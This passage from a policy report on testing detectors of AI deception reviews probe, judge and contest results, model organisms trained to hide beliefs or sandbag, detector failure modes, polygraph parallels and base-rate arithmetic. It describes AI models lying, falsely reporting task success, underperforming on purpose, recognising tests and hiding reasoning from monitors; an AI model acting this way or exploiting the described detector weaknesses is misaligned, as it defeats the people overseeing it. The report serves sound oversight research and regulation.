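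It is also hard for one detector to cover many kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a small Google model. A general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best all-round probe they found reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The difference was largest where the model contradicted known facts under pressure. The general probe scored 0.374 there, worse than chance, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

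Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which threat worries them and choose a probe to match. Their score of 0.797 is an upper limit because they chose each winning probe after seeing the results, which a buyer can't do. Still, an official should be wary of any product with a single score for "deception", and should ask which kinds of deception it covers and how it scores on each.

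### Establish what the subject model believes

Testers have three main ways to show that a model believes the opposite of what it said, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept all three. The conversation may contain a fact that contradicts the model's statement, as when an agent reports success after its tools returned an error. The model may give the true answer when it isn't under pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn the true answer.

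Evidence in the conversation is the easiest to check, but it covers only lies that a careful reader could catch without a detector. Evidence from unpressured answers covers more lies, provided that the answer key is right. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. It counts a wrong answer in a harmful setting as a lie if the model picks the correct option in harmless settings. Cooney and colleagues checked the underlying questions and concluded that roughly a third might have faulty answer keys. In an automated review of one model's transcripts, they then disputed 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. They are unsure how much these errors affected later research.

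Training often provides little evidence of what a model believes, because developers of model organisms usually check only that the model behaves as intended. One team that built models to underperform on purpose, a practice called sandbagging, acknowledged that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many organisms are also built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and secret training, it falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of them. A model this poor at describing itself may not know what its goals are, and so may be unable to lie about them.

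Many existing test sets may contain few or no real lies. A high score on such a set may mean that the detector detects something other than lying, such as traces of a particular kind of training.

The institute addressed this by giving its organisms tasks outside the training data that did not ask about the hidden belief but where it would be useful, such as translations where the grammar depends on the user's sex. The organisms built on the newer of its two starting models acted on the belief in 78% of cases, and those built on the older one in 60%. An earlier organism from another team, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed that the user was male 23% of the time. The institute's maths sandbaggers did best, planning to underperform on 94% of new questions. A score of 100% is unlikely even for an organism that holds the belief, because it can often answer such a question without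 using the belief.

These checks make the labels more trustworthy but do not remove the circularity described earlier. A belief that shows up in one place may be easier to detect in others, so a seller's detector probably performs better on verified lies than it would on lies by a model that concealed its beliefs everywhere.

### Fix the threshold in advance

A tester who sets a detector's threshold after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the detector look best. The institute avoided this by setting each trained detector's threshold beforehand, so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

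Even a threshold chosen in good faith can be wrong, as a discrepancy in the code for Apollo's probe shows. The published method averaged the probe's scores over each answer and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceeded it. The released code instead pooled the scores of individual words, or parts of words, and set the threshold so that 1% of those scores exceeded it. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported performance only by copying this step. When they corrected it, the probe's sensitivity on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since the correct threshold caught fewer lies, it must have been higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

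The original team had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught. Cooney and colleagues thank one of the team's four members, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback. Neither their paper nor their public summary records a reply from the team.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still have this problem. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested a probe on 139 lies from Liars' Bench. In nearly all of them, the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, yet at the benchmark's usual threshold it caught none of the lies. They also compared six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each data set. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

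Other settings also need to be fixed before the test. In the same experiment, a probe that read an earlier layer of the model had an AUROC of 0.109 instead of 0.936. Wording matters for probes that rely on a follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question on one of their two agent benchmarks because a vaguer one produced false alarms in long sessions. That is reasonable in research, but in an official test the seller should have to choose the question before seeing the data.

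### Test on unfamiliar kinds of lie

A detector learns whatever separates the lies from the honest answers in its training examples, which may not be dishonesty. The easiest way to get a high score is to test it on similar examples. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported that probes could recognise deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy. Fairly small models had written the arguments after being told to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions. The researchers caution that asking for a wrong argument may not produce true deception. A seller who quoted only the 90% figure would omit that caveat, which is the most important part of the result.

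In the institute's study, published in June 2026, Cooney and colleagues show how changing the kind of lie can affect a detector. They first tested four detectors on 31 models with publicly available weights, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions that it could answer correctly under neutral instructions. For every question, one prompt encouraged honesty and another induced a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The test set had about 5,000 answers, from 64 prompts of each type.

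All four detectors worked better on more capable models (correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71), which suggests that whatever they respond to becomes clearer as models improve.

The researchers then turned to models trained to lie. They wrote instructions describing seven hidden behaviours, recorded two models following them, and had another AI model tidy up the transcripts. They then trained the two models on the tidied transcripts without the instructions, which produced 13 usable versions. They asked each version directly about its secret, and also asked similar questions it had no reason to lie about. For example, they also asked a version with a hidden belief about the user's sex whether it knew the user's age.

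The table gives median balanced accuracy. For the reasoning judge, the first column gives its scores on the two starting models.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe of Apollo's design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activation probe that asks "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier built on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |

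Two of the four performed at or close to chance. Part of the drop came from misplaced thresholds. The AUROC of Apollo's design, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. But a customer who bought that probe because of the results in the first column would have learned almost nothing from its classifications on these models.

The way the answers were selected inflated the judge's score of 0.82. To ensure that the organisms held the beliefs they denied, the researchers kept only answers in which the written reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge then read that same reasoning. The score therefore shows that a strong AI model can usually detect a lie when the liar's written reasoning reveals the truth, but not how well the judge would do with a model that did not reveal its reasoning.

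To find out why the other detectors failed, the researchers gave an ordinary model the instructions about the user's sex without training it on them. The detector based on Apollo's design and the one that uses unrelated questions still performed at chance, so they could not detect that type of lie even when it came from an instruction. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so training must have caused its decline. These two problems need different fixes, but an official who saw only the overall averages would miss the difference.

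The study acknowledges several limits. All 13 organisms came from two closely related models. Their training resembled following instructions, but a deployed model might start lying for other reasons and in ways that look different internally. No one trained the organisms to evade the detectors, which would have made the test harder.

### Why detectors fail on new lies

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven data sets from four models. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on simple pairs of honest and dishonest instructions were near chance at the usual threshold on most of the sets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested six types of probe on four of the sets. Probes trained on other data had AUROCs from 0.12 to 0.84, while those trained on half of a set and tested on the other half scored between 0.75 and 1.00. The models' activations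 contained a usable signal in each set, but the probes trained on other data had not learned to find it.

Anthropic has published a similar result for a different method. Researchers collected lies in 12 settings and trained the models themselves to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

Some of the failures are worse than chance. A score of 0.12 means that the detector nearly always rated the honest answer as more suspicious than the lie. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its probes on a wide range of deception data, and each one reversed honest and deceptive answers like this on at least one dataset. A customer would have no warning, because the probe would still produce confident scores.

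von Klinski and colleagues identified several causes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them in the voice of 15 characters with false beliefs. Most of eight earlier probes seemed to cope well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. However, every false answer came with an instruction to play a character and every true one with the standard instruction to be helpful, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the character instruction, the institute's "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and Apollo's fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

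They then built three tests in which truth conflicted with some other property. In one, the user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The model gives the true answer, 13, in round brackets and a false answer, 11, in square ones. Nearly all of the eight earlier probes rated the true answer as the lie, apparently because it disobeyed an instruction. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

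Another problem is that a reasoning judge may score well by relying on its own knowledge. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same reply to each: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie in the first group and honest in the second, so its wording gave no clue. Three judges still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have checked whether they knew the answer themselves and assumed that the other model did too. When the comparison was limited to questions the judge knew, or to questions it didn't, it could no longer tell the lies from the honest replies. A seller could present such a score as evidence that the judge can detect what another model knows, but the judge would fail whenever the model hid something the judge did not know.

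### The newer evidence for detectors

The strongest case for detectors comes from results that Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI published in October 2026. They argue that earlier probes were too simple and were trained on too little data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced between lies and honest answers, and trained larger probes that combine information from several layers and many words.

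Researchers tested probes on AI agents that sometimes had a secret second task. On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best AI monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On another, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes performed only slightly better, but they cost far less to run. The monitors might have done better with access to the agents' reasoning, which the researchers withheld because they expect future models to reveal less of it.

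Another test counters the objection that detectors only read text. Two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their transcripts had the same structure once the reasoning was removed. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. It might simply have told the two models apart, since they had different training. But the researchers also found that probes could distinguish a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. On the institute's own organisms, these probes had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the institute's best probe.

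This weakens any claim that probes cannot detect trained lies. The institute's poor results apply only to the detectors it tested, and a seller's better design deserves its own test. Von Klinski and colleagues also showed that better training data can help. After they added examples where the instructions demanded a false answer, a simple probe scored 0.976 when both answers came after the character instruction, and it passed all three of their special tests.

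Both teams acknowledge limits to their results. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their data as largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning. Von Klinski and colleagues designed their training data to remove the confusions they tested for, and they expect others to exist. On one newer model, the institute's probe passed all three special tests but still scored 0.171 in the role-play comparison, and nobody has identified why. A regulator should treat the new probes as good evidence for monitoring products that use the same methods on similar models. The probes do not yet support high confidence about the beliefs of a model that has learned to hide them.

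### Have outsiders repeat the test

Developers who test their own detectors make many small choices, and most will keep the ones that give good results. A blind contest limits this because competitors never see the final test data. For *Aletheia's Quest*, Cadenza Labs and its partners had nine independent teams create the data sets in advance. The organisers planned to run each entry themselves and rank it by average AUROC on hidden data.

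Nineteen teams competed, first on a public leaderboard with two practice sets. According to EleutherAI, the organisers' own baseline judge scored an AUROC of 0.961 on one set but averaged only about 0.56 on the other. A seller who reported only the easier set would appear to have an excellent product. EleutherAI finished the practice stage with 0.945 using model internals and 0.926 without them. Another team, SAIN, overtook it on the last day with roughly 0.97 and 0.95. EleutherAI concedes that the leaderboard was no longer much use for choosing between the top methods, because entries with almost equal scores could behave very differently on a new kind of deception.

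The hidden test had ten data sets. After the contest, Al Zami and colleagues ran their own detectors on the eight they could use. They fixed their procedure before looking at the test answers. Their main detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th among the 30 published entries. An ordinary probe scored 0.784 and would have come fifth. In a second run that included the models' reasoning, a variant reached 0.799 and would have come third. So 28 of the 30 entries scored below 0.80 on those eight sets, well short of the best scores on the practice data.

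The organisers disqualified an early leading entry because it used a more powerful judge model than the rules allowed. This matters as much to buyers, because a seller could test a detector with a powerful judge model and ship it with a cheaper, weaker one.

Outside testers also need enough data and access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how an auditor's lie detection improves with more examples. With only the text of the replies, AUROC averaged 0.698 with 100 transcripts per model and 0.863 with 3,000. With word probabilities as well, it rose from 0.727 to 0.904. An outsider with a small sample and no access to the model may therefore fail to reproduce a sound result, and a seller who controls access can make that more likely. An official should ask what the outside testers received before giving weight to their success or failure.

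### Repeat the test when the model changes

In the institute's tests, Apollo's design had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on its successor, Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests used a new probe for each model, so a customer who kept using the old probe could not count on even 0.84.

Older test results become less reliable as models reveal less of their reasoning, even if the detector stays the same. Cooney and colleagues found that the judge scored 0.95 or more on most of the capable models that write out their reasoning, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. A judge that passed its test on last year's models may therefore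 have much less reasoning to read in this year's.

The other trend is that models more often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of cases in the December report, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Cooney and colleagues describe how this could undermine a detector's results, because a capable model might lie clumsily during a test and save subtler lies for real use. They knew of no direct study of this in lie detection. They see some reason for optimism because testers can check whether a model has evaded a detector, and so could train models to evade one and measure the effect.

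A detector's validation should name the model version it covers. It should lapse when the developer retrains the model, hides or shortens its reasoning, or finds that the model recognises when it is being tested much more often than before. A fixed term of one year, as with boiler inspections, would be too long.

### The six flaws of brain-scan lie detection

Regulators have seen similar research before, on detecting lies with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, the legal scholar Greely reviewed at least 12 peer-reviewed papers on the method published by March 2007. The few that examined individuals reported accuracy of about 70% to 90%. Greely found six major flaws in the research, but at least two American companies were already selling the service.

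| Flaw in the brain-scan studies | Does it recur with AI? |
|---|---|
| No laboratory had replicated another's study | Much less, because researchers often release code and data |
| Studies disagreed about which brain regions were involved in lying | Yes, probes trained on different lies respond to different signals |
| Only three studies predicted whether individuals were lying | Partly, as detectors score each answer but averages can hide total failures |
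| The subjects were few and similar, mostly young, healthy and right-handed | Partly, since many tests use a handful of related models |
| Subjects lied because researchers told them to, with little at stake | Yes, in most training data and many tests |
| Subjects could easily spoil the scan | Yes, and few tests include a model trained to evade the detector |

Some of these flaws are easier to fix when the subject is an AI model rather than a person. A laboratory can run the same model thousands of times, give an exact copy to a rival, and repeat an experiment overnight. The largest brain-scan study had 31 subjects. The institute tested the same number of models but collected thousands of answers, where a scanner would have yielded a few dozen. Replication is also quicker. Outsiders found the error in Apollo's threshold little more than a year after the original paper.

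The artificial setting is harder to fix. Greely contrasted students who hid a playing card on instruction with a suspect who denies a drug deal, and most AI detectors learn from lies more like the students'. Three of the institute's four detectors lost most of their value when the lying came from training rather than from an instruction. Greely worried most about countermeasures. An AI developer has more opportunity to use them than a human suspect does, because it can change the model's internal workings. It may also create a countermeasure by accident if it uses a detector's score in training.

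Greely called brain scans "interesting but not proven", which also fairly describes claims that a detector can show what a model believes. But the 2026 evidence for detecting misbehaviour by agents is better than anything the brain-scan companies had.

### A minimum test protocol

A regulator could require the following from any company that claims to detect lies by AI models. A company that claims only to flag suspicious output could replace the third requirement with evidence that the planted failures really occurred.

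1. **Target.** The seller lists the kinds of deception that the product covers, with an example of each, and the kinds it does not cover. The list states how to treat role-play, omissions and answers that the model openly labels as false.
2. **Frozen product.** Before seeing any test data, the seller deposits the version that customers receive, including the threshold, the judge model, the layers that a probe reads and the wording of any follow-up questions.
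3. **Evidence of belief.** For each lie, the tester records why it thinks the model believed otherwise. For models trained to lie, it also shows the belief at work on tasks outside the training data. A second reviewer labels a random sample without seeing the first labels, and the tester publishes how often they disagree.
4. **Difficult comparisons.** The honest material includes mistakes, refusals, fiction and disobeyed instructions. Some lies have the same wording as honest answers.
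5. **Unfamiliar cases.** The test includes at least one kind of lie and one family of models that the seller did not use in development. Some models lie because of their training and not because of an instruction.
6. **Outside tester.** Someone with no stake in the sale holds the data, runs the product and publishes the number of attempts. The seller provides the same access that the product needs in use.
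7. **Full results.** The report gives sensitivity and the false positive rate at the frozen threshold for every kind of lie and every model, with margins of error. It shows the worst result as prominently as the average.
8. **Expiry.** The results name the model versions they cover and lapse when the model, its visible reasoning or the detector changes materially.

The sample does not have to be very large. If a detector flags none of 300 honest answers, the tester can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate on such answers is below 1%, because a detector with a 1% rate would produce no false alarms in 300 answers only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). If a detector catches 80 of 100 lies of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to that kind of lie is roughly 71% to 87%. Both calculations assume that the answers are independent. Fifty rewordings of one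 question provide much less evidence than fifty different questions, so the tester should report how many distinct questions, prompts and models it used.

Small companies can practice cheaply with the data that the institute, FAR.AI and the contest teams have released. The official test needs new material because a seller can train on public data, deliberately or not, and the detector's score will then measure memorization of the test data.

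## From accuracy figures to wrong decisions

A detector can do well in a fair test and still be wrong about most of the statements it flags. The share it gets wrong depends on its two error rates and on the base rate, which is how common lies are where the customer uses it. The seller can measure the error rates, but the base rate varies by customer. An official who has all three numbers can calculate the expected mistakes by hand, and the method is the same for people and machines.

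### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science of the polygraph for the Department of Energy, which was screening staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The review committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which it thought was higher than the polygraph could achieve, and calculated the results at three thresholds.

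| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to catch 50% of spies | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Set to catch 20% of spies | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, 1,606 people fail, including 8 of the 10 spies, whom investigators must then find by other means. At the last threshold, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their access to secrets. The committee called the choice between these outcomes unacceptable for the department. In 2006, the department stopped screening staff without a specific cause.

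The National Research Council then applied the same test to 10,000 hypothetical criminal suspects, half of them guilty. If the test is set to catch 80% of the guilty, 4,800 people fail, and 4,000 of them are guilty. That means 83% of those who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% in the previous example.

The example also shows why "percent correct" is a poor measure. At the strictest threshold, the test classifies 9,953 of the 10,000 employees correctly, or 99.5%. (The council's text gives 9,959, but that is the number of people who pass, including 8 spies.) Declaring every employee loyal without testing anyone would be correct 99.9% of the time. At the same threshold, the test classifies only 60% of the criminal suspects correctly.

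Sellers can raise a detector's accuracy figure by leaving out the hard cases. In data from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of tests that examiners called inconclusive ranged from 0 to 50%, and an examiner who excludes those tests can look very accurate. An AI detector that declines to score some answers can look more accurate in the same way, so its seller should state how many answers went unscored.

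### Bayes' rule

The share of alarms that are real is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, real and false. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of the three rates:

P(lie | alarm) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The left side is the probability that a flagged statement is a lie. On the right, *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate. In the first row of the spy table, *s* is 0.80, *f* is 0.16 (1,598 of 9,990 innocent people) and *b* is 0.001. The result is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%.

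An official who has only a headline accuracy figure can roughly estimate what share of the people a test flags are lying by assuming that the figure applies equally to liars and honest people. The American Polygraph Association cites studies with accuracy between 80% and 98%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), though most of those studies concerned specific incidents, not screening. Even at 98%, a test of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, would catch nearly all the spies but also fail about 200 innocent people, so spies would make up fewer than 5% of those who failed. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.4% for machine-learning tools that judge from people's words whether they are lying. At that accuracy, only about 0.3% of the people flagged would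 be spies.

The base rate, or the share of people tested who are lying, usually matters most. The National Research Council calculated that the number of false alarms for each liar caught is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is lying than when half are.

### Monitoring a million messages a day

Suppose a company's AI agents write a million messages a day, one in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Each day there would be 1,000 lies and 999,000 honest messages, and the detector would raise 9,990 false alarms.

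The sensitivity first reported for Apollo's probe was 96%, but Cooney and colleagues obtained 73.2% after correcting its threshold. At 96%, the detector catches 960 lies a day, which make up 8.8% of its 10,950 alarms. At 73.2%, it catches 732, which make up 6.8% of its alarms. The two detectors look almost equally unreliable to the person reading the alarms. However, the second misses 268 lies a day, compared with 40 for the first, and nobody sees the missed lies because they raise no alarm.

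Better sensitivity would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Even if the detector caught every lie, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct, because false alarms far outnumber lies. At the current sensitivity, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms from 8.8% to 49%. A tester can check a rate that low fairly easily because honest messages are plentiful. If about 3,000 independent honest messages produce no false alarms, the tester can rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

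Nobody knows the base rate in practice. If one message in 100 were a lie, 49% of the first detector's alarms would be real, but if one in 10,000 were, only about 1% would be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of real alarms across a plausible range of base rates. It also recommends estimating the false alarm rate from the customer's own ordinary traffic. A false alarm rate of 1% on simple requests might rise to 3% at a company whose agents write fiction or negotiate prices. At that rate, if one message in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the first detector's alarms would be real.

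### Clearing a model before release

An auditor who uses a detector to clear a model needs to know what a pass is worth. The formula for a pass replaces the shares that the test flags with the shares that it lets through:

P(deceptive | pass) = ((1 − s) × b) / ((1 − s) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% chance that the model is deceptive and that the test wrongly fails 1% of honest models. If the test catches 96% of deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.891), or about 0.4%. If it catches only 30%, a pass lowers the chance to about 7.3%, so the auditor has learned very little.

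The false positive rate has almost no effect on these results. If the first test wrongly failed 5% of honest models instead of 1%, a model that passed would still have about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive. A seller who cites a low false positive rate therefore hasn't answered a question about missed deception.

The percentages in this example refer to whole models, whereas most published figures refer to single answers. A probe that catches 96% of the lies in a test set might catch a much smaller share of deceptive models if some of those models lie in a way that it never detects. The seller also has to explain how it combines the results for many answers into one verdict. With a 1% false positive rate per answer, an honest model that answers 100 questions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. A rule that fails a model for a single alarm would fail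 most honest models, and a more lenient rule will miss some deceptive ones.

The starting figure of 10% is an assumption, and lowering it can make a weak test look strong. To be 95% sure that a model is not deceptive, an auditor who assumes a 10% chance of deception needs a test that catches more than half of deceptive models. An auditor who assumes a 4% chance is 96% sure before running any test. An official should therefore ask for the assumed probability of deception before the test as well as the probability after it.

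Polygraph officials often overestimated how much a pass showed. The National Research Council found a widespread belief in several agencies that passing cleared a person of suspicion. At the strictest threshold in the spy example, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, so a pass lowers the chance that a person is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245.

### How many test models are enough

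To use the formula for a pass, the auditor needs to know what share of deceptive models the test misses, and small samples leave that share very uncertain. Suppose a seller's detector catches all 13 deceptive models in a trial, the same number the British institute built. A detector that misses 21% of such models would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so the trial rules out only miss rates above about 21%, with 95% confidence. If the detector missed one of the 13, that limit would rise to about 32%.

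If *n* independent tests produce no misses, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Deceptive models tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

In the clearing example, with a miss rate of 21%, a model that passed would still have about a 2.3% chance of being deceptive. A perfect score on 13 models cannot support a lower figure unless the auditor's initial estimate of that chance is below 10%.

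The usual textbook margin of error should not be used here because it relies on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for fewer than a few hundred data points. With no misses in 13 tests, the formula gives a miss rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

The 1,300 tests a seller may cite, 100 questions for each of the 13 models, are not independent. If one model's lies leave no trace that the detector can read, the detector will probably miss all 100 of them, and the last 99 questions add almost no information. Treating these tests as independent is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. It is like interviewing one household 100 times and reporting a survey of 100 households.

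*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey research. The tester divides the total number of answers by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per model and ρ measures how alike the results from one model are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 answers per model and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 1,300 answers are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 13.

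The effect is large in ordinary AI testing too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on popular tests, margins of error that account for related questions could be more than three times as wide as those that don't. Free software now makes this adjustment, including *evalci* (2026), which draws whole groups of related answers when it estimates uncertainty. But *GYROval* warns that the usual corrections become unreliable below about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a statistical test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time.

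Even different models may not count as separate tests. The institute's 13 models covered only seven behaviours and two starting models. If a detector always did equally well on both versions of a behaviour, the trial would amount to seven tests, and a miss rate of up to 35% would still be plausible after a perfect score. If its performance depended only on the starting model, the trial would amount to two tests, and that limit would rise to 78%.

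A trial of 299 independent deceptive models is not feasible for now. Even if it were, the calculation would still assume that the test models are a random sample of the deceptive models auditors will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample. The National Research Council had the same difficulty with polygraph research, which relied on students and military trainees when it ideally needed real spies. The 95% bounds are therefore best cases. Officials can still use them to reject some claims immediately, such as a 99% detection rate that rests on 13 models.

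### What each kind of mistake costs

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the buyer does with the result. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes if it just sends a message to a reviewer. But if a regulator responds to one by announcing that a company's model is deceptive, the company may lose its customers, and a later correction may not bring them back.

Suppose that a false public accusation does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A decision-maker should then make an accusation only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. An alarm in the monitoring example has an 8.8% chance of being correct, far below that threshold. In the clearing example, a model that fails the better test has a 91% chance of being deceptive, which is a good reason to delay its release and investigate but not enough to justify a public accusation.

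The harm from a false alarm on a polygraph depended on when the test took place. The National Research Council judged that wrongly rejecting a job applicant usually does much less harm than wrongly suspecting an employee who has learned specialised work. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. A false alarm about an AI model likewise does less harm before release, when it delays a launch, than afterwards, when customers may depend on the service. The developer's staff and customers suffer harm similar to that caused by polygraph errors.

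Missed deception varies even more in how much harm it does, from an agent's false excuse for skipping a minor task to a hidden aim in a model that millions of people use. The council doubted that anyone could reduce such different harms to one sum of money. It suggested a table listing each policy's cost and the number of people screened, spies remaining and false accusations. An official could ask for the same kind of table for a detector at two or three thresholds, so that people who disagree about how much a false alarm matters can still agree on how many to expect.

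### When a weak signal is worth having

Sellers can rightly reply that a detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the monitoring example, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 messages chosen at random to find one lie, but only about 11 of those flagged by the better detector. Doctors use mammograms in the same way. Most women with a suspicious result don't have cancer, but a follow-up biopsy can identify those who do.

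An alarm is worth checking if the share of alarms that are real, multiplied by the harm that catching a lie prevents, exceeds the cost of the check. If people spent two minutes on each of the 10,950 daily alarms, the company would need about 46 full-time reviewers. If another AI model checked them for five cents each, the company would spend about $550 a day, or 57 cents for each lie caught. Catching almost any lie that matters would be worth that price, as long as the second check works.

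Suppose the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, and it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. It then confirms alarms on 864 lies and about 100 honest messages, so 90% of the remaining alarms are real. If the same misleading features cause errors in both checks, and the second confirms half of the false alarms instead, only 15% of the remaining alarms are real. Two AI models that read the same transcript may well share mistakes. A check that uses other evidence, such as a log of whether the agent ran the tests it reported, is much less likely to repeat the detector's errors.

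The polygraph failed this condition. The National Research Council accepted that a failed test could prompt a detailed investigation, but it found no more accurate test to use before that investigation. AI agents are often easier to check, because their actions leave records. But a suspected hidden aim may leave no record, and the follow-up may be another detector of the same kind. A weak signal is therefore much more useful for monitoring agents' actions than for judging whether a model has a hidden aim.

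Its value also depends on whether anyone carries out the follow-up. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) examines a method for training models on ratings of their answers. A lie detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful and more expensive rater, so a false alarm wastes some of that rater's time. In a variant, every flagged answer receives a penalty, so a false alarm on an honest answer distorts the ratings from which the model learns.

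Customers can make alarms more reliable by using the detector only where lies are more common. If one in 50 of an agent's task-completion reports were false, 66% of the better detector's alarms on such reports would be correct. Testing fewer messages alone doesn't make alarms more reliable. In 2002 a commission on FBI security recommended polygraph tests only for staff who could do the most damage and said this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that this would reduce the number of false positives but would not make any individual result more reliable.

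Defenders of the polygraph also argue that it deters wrongdoing and prompts confessions even when its readings are inaccurate. The council thought this likely, but noted that the effect depends on people believing that the machine works. A seller who makes the same argument about AI would need separate evidence that models lie less when their input indicates that a detector is in use, and that they continue to lie less when it doesn't.

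Easy follow-up checks reduce the harm from false alarms but don't catch lies that the detector never flagged. In the example, the second check wrongly dismisses 96 real alarms a day, which raises the number of missed lies from 40 to 136. The National Research Council worried that agencies would relax other precautions once employees had passed a polygraph. A developer could make the same mistake by dropping its other audits because a detector that catches 30% of deceptive models had raised no alarm.

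## What sellers should have to disclose

A buyer needs a detector's error rates to work out how many of its alarms will be false, and usually only the seller has them. A regulator can require the seller to publish them without deciding whether the product is good enough. Texas imposed this kind of duty in 2024 on a company that sold AI software to hospitals. The European Union's AI Act includes a similar duty, but it probably doesn't cover most detectors of AI deception.

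### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries and notes for patients' medical records. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and had announced generating more than 5.4 million summaries. The company also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

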